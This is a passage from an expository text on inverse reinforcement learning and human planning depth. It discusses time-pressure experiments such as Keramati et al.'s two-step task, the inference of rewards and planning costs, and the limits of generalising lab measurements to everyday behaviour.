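An experimenter can also change how far ahead people plan. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) did this with time pressure in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*. Players made two choices in a row, each between two pictures. Each picture led to its usual destination 70 per cent of the time and to another otherwise. One of four final places held a point, which stayed there for about five rounds before moving. Fifteen people had 2 seconds for each choice and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. Both groups earned money for points.

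In this game, deep and shallow planners choose differently after an unusual event. Suppose the first picture a player chooses leads to its usual destination, the second leads to an unusual one, and the player finds the point there. Someone who plans both steps will switch to the other first-step picture in the next round, because it offers a better chance of reaching the same final place. Someone who plans only one step, and relies on a remembered value for the place that step leads to, will repeat the first choice.

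Players under time pressure showed less of the two-step pattern and more of the one-step pattern, though the increase in the one-step pattern was significant only after rounds in which they had won a point. A fitted model that mixed the two strategies gave more weight to the shallower one in the hurried group (p < 0.01). The groups were small, but the analyses agree on the main result. Unlike Ada, the players took some account of what lay beyond their plan. There were no points at the first step, so a player who counted nothing after it would have had no reason to prefer either picture. Remembered values served as the rough estimate Ṽ in the definition of planning depth.

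This kind of manipulation can test IRL. If a person's foresight changes but their preferences do not, the inferred reward should stay the same. Suppose a patient person who values the far prize at 3 always plans four steps when unhurried, but under time pressure stops at three on 79 per cent of choices, like the earlier agent whose planning depth varied. An analyst who assumes four steps throughout infers that the far prize is worth 3 without time pressure and 0.71 with it. Time pressure should not make anyone value a prize three-quarters less, so the analyst has good reason to suspect the model of planning.

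A better model would keep one reward for both conditions and let only the planning depth change. The analyst can fit the reward to unhurried choices, then adjust the depth and check whether the same reward predicts the hurried ones. Because of potential shaping, comparing predictions is safer than comparing reward numbers.

Time pressure might also make people more careless, or make them want to finish quickly. Experimenters can check for this by placing both prizes one step away, where planning depth hardly matters. If time pressure changes those choices too, it has affected more than how far ahead people plan. Its effect on habits also seems to vary. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, studied 60 people whose habits sometimes agreed with their goals and sometimes conflicted with them. They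 found that the interaction between habits and goals depends on context. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, obtained different results from two common tests of habit. Experimenters should therefore confirm that time pressure made planning shallower in their own task.

A reward that passes the test can still be wrong. If someone is impatient with or without a clock, an analyst who assumes patience will infer too low a value for distant prizes in both conditions. A very flexible planner model can also fit any change in behaviour without changing a false reward. Failing the test is more informative, provided that the manipulation did not change preferences.

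Keramati and colleagues did not run this test, because they set the reward themselves instead of inferring it. Felso's waiting experiment comes closer, although it inferred planning costs instead of rewards. The waits changed the costs of effort and depth but not the cost of moving the mouse, yet the inferred mouse cost rose, as did one of the costs for search order. The method apparently attributed part of the effect of waiting to costs that the experimenter had not changed.

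### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Calibration, process tracing and time pressure all measure planning in one setting, but the analyst usually wants to understand behaviour in another. Shah and colleagues gave their simulated agents the same biases across tasks, but they call this a strong assumption for people, who may have rules of thumb for particular kinds of problem.

Felso's largest study gives the most direct evidence on whether people's planning in a game reflects their planning elsewhere. It compared the inferred planning costs of 710 people with their answers to questionnaires, including three about planning and considering the future. After adjusting for age, gender and cognitive ability score, the costs did not significantly improve the prediction of any of the 15 questionnaire measures, although the sample was large enough to detect even a fairly small relationship. This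 is discouraging for anyone hoping to measure a person's foresight with a short game and use the measurement elsewhere. However, questionnaires record how people say they plan, which may differ from how they do plan, and Felso had not established that the inferred costs would be the same if someone played again a week later.

There is some evidence of consistency within a single task. In the experiment by Keramati and colleagues, people who planned less deeply at the first choice also tended to rely more on habit at the second. But both choices were made in the same game and session.

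Familiarity is another reason for caution, because its effect on planning depth may differ between tasks. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* proposes a model in which remembered values become more accurate with experience, so further search is less worthwhile and planning becomes shallower. But van Opheusden and colleagues found that four-in-a-row players planned more deeply as they gained experience. These findings need not conflict, since a board game keeps producing new positions, while a daily commute mostly repeats old ones. A person who plans carefully in an unfamiliar game may still drive to work largely from memory.

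An analyst can make the calibration task more like the behaviour of interest, for example by having drivers follow familiar routes in a simulator and paying them to arrive early. But this makes the reward less certain, because a driver may also care about comfort or dislike a particular junction, and the analyst could mistake either for a failure to plan. An abstract game lets the analyst control the reward better, but people are less likely to plan in it as they do when driving.

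Process tracing has a similar drawback. It requires a task in which people must reveal information before they can use it, and it misses anything they already remember. Charging for each click, or making people wait after it, can also change how they think. Forty rounds of the spider game took about 13 minutes, which is practical for a volunteer. A doctor's existing treatment records, however, contain no such clicks. Applying time pressure requires even more control. To test whether an inferred reward stays the same under time pressure, a researcher can hurry someone playing for points, but should not hurry a doctor treating real patients. The doctor could make similar decisions about simulated patients, though the researcher would still have to show that the doctor plans as far ahead for them as for real ones.
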